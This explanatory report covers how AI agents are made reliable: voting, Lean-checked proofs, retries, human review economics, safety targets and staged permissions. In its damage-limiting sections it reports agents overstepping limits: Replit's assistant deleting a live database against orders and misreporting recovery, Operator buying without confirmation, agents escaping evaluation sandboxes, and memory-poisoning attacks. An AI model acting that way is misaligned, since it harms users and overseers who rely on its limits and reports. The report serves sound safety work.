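Agents also repair some mistakes without an outside check, though probably far fewer than 90%. In *MASIF* (2026), a study of systems in which several agents work together, agents corrected 20.3% of intermediate failures themselves and worked around another 14.3%. An agent that repaired 35% of its mistakes would complete the 100-step task 52% of the time if all its unrepaired mistakes were fatal. That estimate is too pessimistic, because some of the remaining failures in the study had no effect on the result.

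### A million steps without an error

In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A third peg can hold disks temporarily. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Leading models in 2025 could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero with a few more disks.

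*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle with gpt-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model. MAKER makes a separate request to the model for every move. The request contains the strategy, the current positions of the disks and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the new positions. Because each request leaves out the rest of the history, a long record of earlier work can't cause errors.

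MAKER also puts every move to a vote. It collects answers until one is $k$ votes ahead of every other. If each answer is right with probability $p$, and all the wrong answers are identical (the worst case), the vote picks the right move with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

The table shows the lead that would give a 95% chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves without an error:

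| Wrong answers per move | Lead needed | Average votes per move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 | 3 |
| 1% | 4 | 4 |
| 10% | 8 | 10 |
| 40% | 42 | 210 |

The model made roughly one mistake per 1,000 answers, so the researchers required a lead of three votes. At that error rate, a task 1,000 times as long would need a lead of only four, so the total cost grows only slightly faster than the number of steps. Using a more expensive reasoning model would have cost more in total than gpt-4.1-mini with voting, even if the reasoning model had never made a mistake.

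Voting works only if the model doesn't keep making the same mistake. In a trial, gpt-4.1-mini ran twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves and got no move wrong both times. MAKER also discards any answer that is in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens. Once answers exceeded about 700 tokens, the model's error rate jumped to around 10%, apparently because its reasoning had become confused. Discarding these answers mattered most on the few moves where the model tended to repeat an error, though one move still took 18 rounds of voting.

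### Where voting fails

The same method can fail on a much shorter puzzle. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested models on Checkers Jumping, in which two blocks of pieces swap places by sliding and jumping along a line. With 13 pieces in each block, the solution takes 195 moves. OpenAI's o4-mini failed in all 50 attempts, even though each move needed a three-vote lead.

The model got most moves right almost every time but a few wrong more than half the time. Voting makes the model less accurate on those few. If a model is right 40% of the time and its wrong answers are all the same, voting until one answer leads by three picks the right answer only 23% of the time. Collecting more votes lowers the chance further.

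Pushkin and Abbé's method raised o4-mini's success rate on this puzzle from 0% to 76%. The method accepts a move if 13 separate answers agree. Otherwise, it asks the model to plan eight moves ahead from both the current position and the one before it, then takes a vote on the moves in those plans. When the model plans ahead, an early mistake can lead to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to correct it. Planning ahead made o4-mini slightly less accurate on average but more accurate on the hardest moves.

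Different models tended to fail on different moves, so combining models might also help on this puzzle. This may not help in other work, because models that judge written answers often make the same mistakes.

Few real jobs can be divided as neatly as Towers of Hanoi. Meyerson and colleagues gave the model the strategy and knew in advance what counted as one step, so they tested only whether it could carry out a plan. The positions of the disks gave the model everything it needed to know, and a program could count votes by looking for identical answers. The researchers acknowledge that an ordinary program can solve the puzzle, which they chose to test long, error-free work.

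The steps of a real job can depend on each other, as they do in tax work. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) divides a decision about value-added tax into five steps: classifying the sale, deciding which jurisdiction's rules apply, finding the rate, looking for exemptions, and deciding whether the buyer or the seller has to account for the tax. A wrong classification can bias all four later steps. Voting on each of those steps could then produce confident answers about the wrong kind of sale.

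The freight company's legal brief has no obvious list of steps, and two good versions of a paragraph will almost never match word for word. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that another model could judge whether two versions make the same argument, but that model would also make mistakes. They also tried a version of MAKER that divides up the task on its own and got promising early results, though only on multiplying large numbers.

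### Seventeen million lines of proof

Formal mathematics is a rare case of long, difficult work in which a computer can check every step. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs. Its kernel, a small program, accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules.

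On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function that helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Alpöge published the proof as Lean code instead of a traditional paper. The code has about 17 million lines in 175,187 files, probably more than all the Lean code people have ever written.

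Computers could check the whole proof, which was too long for anyone to read in a day. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Lean's kernel accepted every file. A second kernel, written independently by other programmers, accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and intermediate results that the main theorems depend on. Even an excellent human review would not be enough for a proof this long. If each of those items had a one-in-a-million chance of containing an error that reviewers missed, the whole proof would have only a 23% chance of being free of errors.

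The check also made it safe to rewrite the proof. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau, Claude and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. The new version also passed every check, so mathematicians could trust it without comparing it with the original line by line.

Checking on this scale requires a lot of computing power. When Anthropic asked the mathematician Kevin Buzzard to examine an earlier proof of 13 million lines, his own machine ran out of memory. He needed one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, as he explains in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

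### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that it proves what its author meant to prove. Buzzard gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no three positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n+b^n=c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. A natural way to write this in Lean uses its natural number type, which includes zero. This makes the statement false, because $0^3+0^3=0^3$, but Lean still accepts it as well formed and would reject only an attempt to prove it.

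In that example the mistake makes a proof impossible, so somebody would eventually notice. A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of which came with Lean code. In about 38 of the 290, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" might have assumed so.

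Mathematicians had already settled how to write the statement of the Riemann hypothesis. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), experts had vetted the version in Mathlib, Lean's main library. Two separate tools then confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that version. Other statements are much harder to vet. The classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard has not yet met anyone who claims to have checked them carefully.

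The same problem is more serious outside mathematics, because people often disagree about what they want or leave part of it out. An agent could prove that a login page never accepts an empty password. The proof would still hold if the page accepted the password "password", or if an attacker could get in through the password reset page. Someone has to think of those cases and write them down before a computer can check them.

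Proofs can still help with well-defined parts of a program. According to Lean's website, Amazon Web Services uses Lean to verify Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may do what in a computer system. The engineers write a model of Cedar in Lean and prove that it is secure. They then run the model and the real software on the same inputs to see whether they behave alike. The proof covers only the model, so the evidence that the real software is secure comes partly from testing.

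In medicine, a computer could prove that a dose follows from a guideline and the facts in the patient's record, but not that the woman with adrenal insufficiency takes her tablets or that the guideline suits her. In law, a program could confirm that each conclusion follows from its premises, but lawyers often argue about whether a court should accept a premise, such as a particular reading of a clause in a lease.

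### Stored plans and notes

A long task may involve more material than a model can take in at once, so scaffolds let an agent store its plan and progress outside the model and load only what it needs for the next part. This works especially well for formal proofs, because once the proof checker Lean has accepted an intermediate result, another agent can use it without reading its proof.

Claude wrote the earlier 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days of largely autonomous work. The proof includes 29,500 intermediate theorems (Anthropic, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, 2026). In November, a team of 1,000 agents reproduced a formal proof of the theorem using general tools and a shared database (Martin, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, 2026). One success can't show how much the database contributed, because the agents also had Lean to check their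 work.

Pushkin and Abbé made a more direct comparison of two methods for solving puzzles. In one, the model made as many moves as it could, then started afresh with only the current position. In the other, it started afresh after every move. The second method usually did better, which suggests that a short, accurate record is more useful than a long history. On the harder puzzles, however, GPT-5.2 did better when it made more moves before starting afresh.

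Notes can also preserve mistakes. If an agent misreads the name of a database column and records it in its plan, the error carries over each time the agent starts afresh. In their work on reliability engineering, Pan and colleagues cite demonstrations in which attackers planted false entries in an agent's memory that later steered its actions. They recommend recording where each stored item came from and what authority it has. An agent could then give more weight to a test result than to its own earlier guess.

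### Trying the whole task again

An agent can also attempt an entire task several times and keep a result that passes a check. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the check accepts all good work and catches a share $d$ of the failures. If the agent keeps trying until something passes, the chance that the accepted result is right is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)(1-d)}.$$

| Success rate per attempt | Detection rate of the check | Average number of attempts | Accepted results that are right |
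|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 1.7 | 83% |
| 50% | 99% | 2.0 | 99% |
| 10% | 80% | 3.6 | 36% |
| 10% | 99% | 9.2 | 92% |

Retrying a harder task requires a more accurate check, because the agent produces more wrong results for each right one. If the agent can't do the task at all, any result that passes the check is wrong.

Letting an agent retry failed tasks can make it much more reliable where good tests exist to check its work. On the software issues that Bjarnason and colleagues used, up to five attempts per issue with a perfect check would have raised DeepSWE-preview's success rate from 34% to 53%, at up to five times the cost. Retrying helps much less when a model fails the same questions every time. When GPT-6.2 Astra failed easy general questions, it mostly failed the same ones on each attempt.

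Mathematicians can tolerate many failures because a wrong proof does no damage if Lean rejects it. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that an unreleased version of Claude tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis in August 2026. The hypothesis concerns the points where the Riemann zeta function equals zero, and Claude still raised the share of them proven to fit it from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. Anthropic did not expect those techniques to lead to a full proof, but Alpöge and Claude had one about three months later.

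An agent can retry a task only if it can discard the failed attempts. It can draft a legal brief five times before a lawyer files one version, and it can delete a failed branch of code. But it can't send five prescriptions to a pharmacy to find out which one works.

### Stopping to ask

An agent that recognises a doubtful step can ask a person instead of guessing. Suppose it gets 1% of its steps wrong and asks about the five steps in every hundred that it is least sure of. If those five contain 60% of its errors and the person always answers correctly, its chance of completing a 100-step task rises from 37% to 67%. Asking about five random steps would raise it only to about 38%.

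In the Princeton experiment, most agents' stated confidence was a weak guide to when they were wrong. Disagreement between repeated answers can be a better guide. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer for a move in Checkers Jumping 60% of the time and the right answer otherwise. A majority vote will usually pick the wrong move, but 13 separate answers will almost never all agree, and that disagreement is a sign that the move needs checking. There is no such sign when the model makes the same mistake every time, like the agent that left out the same 184 eyes in run after run.

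Some companies already pass doubtful cases to people. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes teams that use a model to score their confidence in each response. They send low-scoring responses to an expert, along with a random sample of the high-scoring ones. Without that sample, these teams would not find out how often high-scoring responses are wrong.

Asking for human help too often removes much of the benefit of using an agent. Doctronic's prescribing system, for example, often sent uncontroversial cases to doctors. To reduce referrals without increasing errors, a team needs an agent that is better at recognising its own mistakes. Just lowering the threshold for acting without a referral would let more mistakes through.

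### Limiting the damage

However good these methods are, some mistakes will get through. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding assistant and had told it to make no more changes. It deleted his live database, which contained records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he did. Rabanser and colleagues include this among cases where agents looked capable in internal assessments but failed in actual use.

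Lemkin's instruction didn't protect the database because an instruction is only more text for the model to process. Other software enforces permissions, so the assistant's delete command would have failed if it had had read-only access to the live database. If it had been working on a separate test copy, the command would have destroyed only test data. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones.

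Backups limit the loss when a destructive command gets through. Suppose an agent runs 200 commands a day and one in 10,000 destroys data. Over 250 working days, it will destroy data about five times. With hourly backups that the agent can't delete, its users lose at most an hour of work each time, plus the time it takes to restore the data. But backups can't undo a sent email, a payment or a leaked password.

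People should therefore approve actions like these in advance, and the agent must not be able to skip the request. In 2025 OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used websites for people, made a purchase without getting the required confirmation from the user. A shop's payment system could prevent this by refusing any order without a code from the customer's phone. Pan and colleagues recommend describing an agent's job as carefully as a junior operator's and restricting its access like that of an untrusted account. They also want the controls on its actions to be independent of the agent, so that it can't waive them.

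Test environments need the same care. Pan and colleagues discuss cybersecurity evaluations, reported in 2026 by organisations including OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, in which agents got past the limits of their test environment or used an open connection to affect real systems. The testers had reduced or switched off some of the usual safeguards. Pan and colleagues identify four failures in such a case: the agent found a way out, nothing stopped it as it left, it acted on systems it had no permission to touch, and nobody was supervising the environment closely enough. Fixing any one of the first three might have prevented the damage. In October 2026 Anthropic also reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use.

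Adding agents can make permissions harder to enforce. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which some teams of agents completed more tasks when they passed work down through more levels, but also broke more rules about what they were allowed to do. Limiting only the top agent may therefore not be enough.

### What deployed teams do

Companies that use agents in real work often avoid long autonomous tasks altogether. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed 306 practitioners between July and October 2025, and analysed the 86 responses about systems that were already in use or in a pilot. They also interviewed 20 teams. Not everyone answered every question:

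| Practice | Share | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes at most 10 steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 survey responses |
| People check whether outputs are correct | 74% | 31 survey responses |
| A model checks outputs | 52% | 31 survey responses |
| The agent follows a workflow that people designed | 80% | 20 interviews |
| The team uses a model without further training | 70% | 20 interviews |

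The arithmetic at the start of this section supports a limit of ten steps. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right will complete ten without an error about 90% of the time, and a person can then correct the work before the agent continues. But this requires someone to be available every ten steps.

The designed workflows make an agent's work easier to check. For example, one team's agent, which helps clinicians get approval from insurers, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The agent decides how to do each step, but it can't skip or add steps. Only one of the 20 teams let its agent explore freely, and it did so in an isolated environment with strict automatic tests.

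Teams also limit what agents can damage. One agent investigates faults in live systems and writes bug reports, but it can't change anything. Some work in an isolated copy until their changes pass a set of rules, and others have only the access rights of the employee using them. About half of the surveyed systems serve a company's own staff, who can notice and correct errors more easily than customers can.

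Newer models don't automatically make agents more reliable. Some teams keep running an old model because switching would break the prompts and tests they designed around it. Reliability was still the main difficulty in development. Core technical performance, which includes reliability, was the top priority for 38% of respondents, while 3% chose governance.

The survey shows what teams chose to do, but not how much each choice reduced errors. Many respondents came from the researchers' professional networks, and only 31 people answered the question about checking. The answers date from 2025, when agents were much weaker, so teams may now allow more steps. But the 11-day proof of Fermat's Last Theorem doesn't show that an insurance agent can safely work alone for as long. Lean could check the proof at every step, while the insurance team may learn of a mistake only when a patient's approval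 is delayed.

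## How reliable must an agent be to work without review?

Most teams that use agents still have people check the results, which takes time even when they find no errors. As an agent improves, review may eventually prevent too little harm to justify the time it takes.

### When review pays for itself

Let $e$ again be the agent's error rate and $d$ the reviewer's detection rate. Let $R$ be the cost of one review, and $L$ the loss that catching an error prevents, after subtracting the cost of repairing it. Without review, the expected loss per output is $eL$. With review, it is $R + e(1-d)L$. Review is therefore worth its cost as long as

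$$e\,d\,L > R, \qquad\text{or}\qquad e > \frac{R}{dL}.$$

If a review takes 15 minutes and catches 80% of errors, the thresholds are:

| Loss from an uncaught error | Failure rate below which review costs more than it saves |
|---|---|
| 1 hour of work | 31% |
| 10 hours | 3.1% |
| 100 hours | 0.31% |
| 1,000 hours | 0.03% |

An agent that is wrong 1% of the time could therefore write internal meeting notes without review, but not code that handles customers' passwords. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) uses a similar rule to choose which fields of a scanned document a person should check, and concludes that one confidence cutoff for every field is generally not the best policy. For example, a person should check a payment amount at a lower risk of error than a street name. The rule also accounts for mistakes that reviewers introduce. If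 1% of fields are wrong after review and the software alone would get 0.8% wrong, review does harm even if it costs nothing.

A reviewer can also check part of the work. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed drafts written by AI. Each lookup took 3 minutes, a full check took nine lookups, and an error that got through added 10 hours, so a full check saved time on average when more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong. Almost every review checked nothing when the error rate was below about that level and everything when it was above. But a single lookup caught 32% of the faulty drafts. At an error rate of 5%, the expected total time per draft is about 23 minutes with one lookup, 27 with a full check and 30 with no check.

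Errors that spread strengthen the case for reviewing some of an agent's actions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models the cost per action when an agent takes a share $a$ of its actions without review:

$$T(a) = c_r(1-a) + h\,a(1+\beta a).$$

Here $c_r$ is the cost of a review, $h$ is the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and $\beta$ reflects how much worse errors become when they build on other unreviewed actions. In the example given, the best policy leaves 78% of actions unreviewed when $h$ is about a third of $c_r$, 8% when $h$ is 80% of $c_r$, and none when $h$ exceeds $c_r$. The model optimistically assumes that a review prevents all harm.

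An agent can become useful without becoming more accurate if its work becomes cheaper to review. *The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that if the cost of checking is what holds back AI in regulated firms, buyers should ask a vendor whether the system can detect its own errors and whether people can trace its citations. Checking a legal judgment can take nearly as long as making it, but a clerk can compare a date in a form with the original in seconds, so a tool that copies dates may pay for itself even if someone checks every one.

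### Rare, expensive errors

The formula uses the average loss per error, which a few very large losses can dominate. Suppose 999 errors in 1,000 each cause a loss of one hour and the other causes a loss of 10,000 hours. The average is 11 hours, so the threshold is 2.8%. But a team that examined 100 errors would have a 90% chance of seeing only one-hour errors. If so, it would estimate the average loss at one hour and stop reviewing at a failure rate of 31%, eleven times the correct threshold. Pan and colleagues consider this pattern common in agents, with most failures harmless and a few catastrophic.

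Even an accurate average loss doesn't show whether an agent's user could bear the worst loss. If one agent causes a 10-hour loss on 10% of its tasks and another causes a 10,000-hour loss on one task in 10,000, both lose an average of one hour per task. Over the worst 1% of tasks, the first agent's average loss is 10 hours and the second's is 100. Risk analysts call this average over the worst cases conditional value at risk. A large company might accept either agent, but a small clinic could close after one failure by the second.

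A team should set a separate limit for any action that could do catastrophic harm, or make the action impossible without approval. An agent's skill at formatting invoices, for example, does not show that it can be trusted to delete the accounts database.

### How many clean trials it takes

An agent that never failed in testing may still fail in use. If its true failure rate is $e$, it completes $n$ independent trials without a failure with probability $(1-e)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $e$ at which that probability falls to 5%:

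$$e = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Twenty trials without a failure therefore rule out only failure rates above 13.9%, and fifty rule out rates above 5.8%, as *Physical AI* (2026) calculates for robots. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a plan for testing whether agents damage computer networks, uses the same rule to estimate that showing a rate below 1% takes a few hundred runs per condition. Showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and the 0.03% threshold in the table above takes about 9,600.

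These numbers assume no failures. Showing a failure rate below 0.1% takes about 4,700 trials if one fails and about 6,300 if two fail. *CORE-RL* (2026) reports the same pattern for a looser standard. Showing a failure rate under 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one and 306 with ten.

Reviewers also count an output as clean when they miss its error. If they catch only 80% of errors, the agent must produce about 12,000 apparently clean outputs instead of 9,600. Reviewing them at 15 minutes each takes 3,000 hours. A team that already reviews all the work collects this evidence without extra effort, but a team that runs a separate test would need at least another 12,000 unreviewed tasks to save as much time as the test took. A single broken test could also invalidate the count, which is one of METR's reasons for not publishing a 99% time horizon.

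The trials must also be independent. Suppose a team runs an agent 100 times on each of 30 cases and sees no failures. If the outcome depends entirely on the case, as it nearly did for many of the tasks METR gave GPT-5, the team has only 30 independent trials. The upper bound on the failure rate is then about 10%, rather than the 0.1% that 3,000 independent trials would give.

Clustered failures also make trends look more certain than they are. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 cases of self-driving test cars leaving autonomous mode in California between 2017 and 2019. Waymo's rate per mile seemed to fall by about 2% a month, but its monthly counts varied about twice as much as independent events would have. Once the researchers allowed for this, they could not distinguish the decline from chance.

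Old trials can become irrelevant when the inputs or the model change. A prescribing agent could handle 3,000 summer renewals correctly and fail in winter, when more patients take a new antiviral that interacts with their usual medicine. A clinic that handles 500 renewals a month takes six months to collect the 3,000 trials needed to show an error rate below 0.1%. If its vendor updates the model every two months, the clinic never tests any version enough. Some results from one version may apply to the next, but the clinic would need a reason to think the update left the relevant behaviour unchanged.

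### Targets in aviation and industry

Safety engineers have long set failure targets according to the possible harm. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration for large aircraft, gives these limits for each way a system can fail:

| Worst effect of the failure | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Minor: slightly more work for the crew or some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
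| Major: significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic: several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The last figure comes from rough arithmetic in the 1960s, when British regulators were certifying Concorde. They put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of them to aircraft systems, which gave a target of one per 10 million flight hours. They then assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the target equally among them, giving each a limit of one per billion flight hours.

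Nobody could confirm a rate of one failure in a billion flight hours by testing, because it would take three billion flight hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Manufacturers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of separate parts. The FAA requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, and manufacturers must check whether failures they treat as independent could share a cause. The agency acknowledges that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible, and accepts a disciplined development process as part of the evidence. A calculated rate that meets the target is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

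IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, sets a target for each safety function, such as a valve that opens when the pressure in a tank gets too high. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which publishes the standard, lists four safety integrity levels (IEC, 2022). A level 1 function cuts the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and a level 4 function by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000. If an accident would otherwise kill someone about once in 10 years, a level 1 function that cuts the risk by a factor of 80 would reduce this to about once in 800 years.

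A level 4 function may therefore fail at most once in every 10,000 to 100,000 times it has to act. Rabanser and colleagues give only the stricter figure, one in 100,000, as the limit. For functions that work continuously, the instrument maker PR electronics lists level 4 as one dangerous failure in 100 million to one billion hours, which is close to aviation's strictest target.

These numbers don't transfer directly to agents. An hour of flight is a fairly standard unit of exposure, while an hour of an agent's work could involve one action or thousands. Aircraft parts wear out at rates engineers can measure, but an agent's errors more often resemble design faults, which appear whenever certain conditions arise. Two agents that run on the same model tend to fail together, so multiplying their failure rates would make the pair look much safer than it is.

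Design faults also cause failures in industry. In a British study of 34 incidents involving control systems, cited by the IEC, 44% of the primary causes were mistakes in the specification and 20% were changes made after the system entered service. Vague instructions and frequent model updates expose an agent to the same two kinds of failure.

BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, a draft of the third edition of IEC 61508, divides AI software into three classes. The draft covers class I and, with additional requirements, class II. Class III is roughly software that engineers have no accepted way to show is safe, and for this class the draft covers only the hardware that runs the software. A general-purpose language model would probably be in class III.

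Setting a target for the safeguard instead of the whole machine applies much better to AI agents. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) describes designs in which ordinary software takes over when it detects danger, or a supervisor restricts the AI to a set of safe actions. Suppose an agent proposes a dangerous overdose once in 1,000 prescriptions, and a simple program blocks 99% of them. A dangerous overdose would then reach a patient once in 100,000 prescriptions, even though the agent is no more accurate. The same program would not help the woman with adrenal insufficiency if the agent renewed a dose that is within the normal range but too low for her.

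### Should an agent only have to beat a professional?

Some people would let an agent work alone once it makes fewer serious errors than the professional who would otherwise do the job. Kalra and Groves made this case for self-driving cars in a 2017 study for the research organisation RAND. In most of their scenarios, allowing cars that were 10% safer than human drivers saved more lives than waiting for nearly perfect ones.

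Professionals make many errors. Singh, Meyer and Thomas estimated in 2014 that about 5% of American adults in outpatient care experience a diagnostic error each year. A 2022 review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality estimated, from a few small studies in other countries, that 5.7% of emergency-room visits involve a diagnostic error and 0.3% involve one that causes serious harm. In the triage experiment with OpenAI's o1, physicians failed to give an exact or very close diagnosis in about 45% of cases. That rate is nearly eight times the review's, probably because the physicians had little information at triage and the grading was strict.

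Good measurements are scarcer in law and software. About 6% of citations in US court filings were defective even before ChatGPT, but that figure doesn't cover bad advice or missing arguments. In Google's 2024 DORA survey, the best group of software teams reported that about 5% of their releases caused a failure that needed immediate attention, while the worst group reported about 40%. Many of these teams already used AI. An agent's error rate is comparable with a professional's only if both handle the same cases and the same graders judge the results. The maintainers in METR's study, for example, rejected nearly a third of the human fixes their own projects had once accepted.

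For some people, the alternative to an agent is no service at all. Suddenly stopping hydrocortisone can be life-threatening for a patient with adrenal insufficiency. If 5% of patients would otherwise run out of medicine, an agent that gets 1% of prescription renewals wrong could prevent more harm than it causes. This argument is strongest for patients who can't reach a doctor. For everyone else, an unreviewed agent also has to do better than one whose work a doctor reviews.

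People who want a higher standard point out that one system can repeat an error across far more patients than one doctor can. If a doctor with 1,000 patients misunderstands a drug interaction that affects 2% of them, 20 patients are at risk. The same misunderstanding in a system that serves a million patients puts 20,000 at risk. The system could still have a lower average error rate than doctors, because it avoids many of their other mistakes. On the other hand, its developer can correct the fault for everyone at once, while a thousand doctors would each have to learn of it.

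Another objection is that it is unclear who is responsible for an agent's errors, and a low error rate does not fix that. A reasonable minimum for an agent that replaces one professional is therefore that it does better than that person on the same cases. An agent that replaces thousands of people also needs a limit on how many cases one fault can affect before somebody notices.

### Widening and narrowing an agent's permissions

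A team can stop reviewing one kind of action at a time, starting with actions that are easy to undo. A coding agent might first merge corrections to documentation on its own, then small changes with good tests, while still asking for approval before it touches customer data.

The evidence for letting an agent work without review should come from the same kind of work it will be allowed to do, and there should be more of it when errors could do more harm. The first stage in two of Utah's prescribing pilots lasts 250 cases. A perfect record over that many independent cases would show an error rate below about 1.2%, which might be low enough for prescribing acne cream but not blood thinners.

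The team also needs to test the agent together with the rule that decides when a person steps in. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose a way to do this in *READY or Not*. They run the agent on one set of cases and choose the cheapest review policy that meets a reliability target. They then freeze the policy and test it on new cases, because a policy chosen to fit the first set may do worse on others.

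A test of the procedure covered 16 agent systems and 750 audits of patient records, such as checking whether a patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%. To reach a target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's audits but 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Over 1,000 audits at 15 minutes each, that difference is 24 hours of a reviewer's time. A target of 76% would be far too low for treatment decisions, but the procedure also works with stricter targets and with a limit on the worst losses.

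Ordinary cases may contain few of the conditions that cause severe failures, so the team should create them in tests. Pan and colleagues recommend testing the agent with corrupted memory, broken tools and targets it has no permission to touch, and checking whether the safeguards detect and contain the damage. These tests don't measure how often the agent fails in normal use, so they can't replace a sample of real work.

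After widening a permission, the team should keep reviewing a random sample of the agent's work. Small samples reveal a decline slowly. If the error rate rises to 2%, a monthly sample of 25 cases has a 40% chance of containing at least one error, while a sample of 150 has a 95% chance.

Pan and colleagues recommend responses that grow with the severity of the risk, from recording more detail to isolating the system. For a deployed agent, that could mean:

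| What happens | A reasonable response |
|---|---|
| The random sample contains more errors than before | Review a larger share until someone finds the cause |
| The model, prompt or tools change | Restore review for any work the change could affect, and test again |
| A new kind of case appears | Send those cases to a person |
| The agent tries something outside its permissions | Pause it and check the access controls, even if no harm followed |
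| The agent causes severe or irreversible harm | Withdraw that permission at once |

An agent should lose permissions more easily than it gains them, because a failure count doesn't show how serious each failure was. One failure in 3,000 trials, instead of none, raises the upper bound on the failure rate only from about 0.1% to 0.16%. But if that failure was a deleted customer database, the team should remove the agent's permission to delete data that day, without waiting for a second failure.
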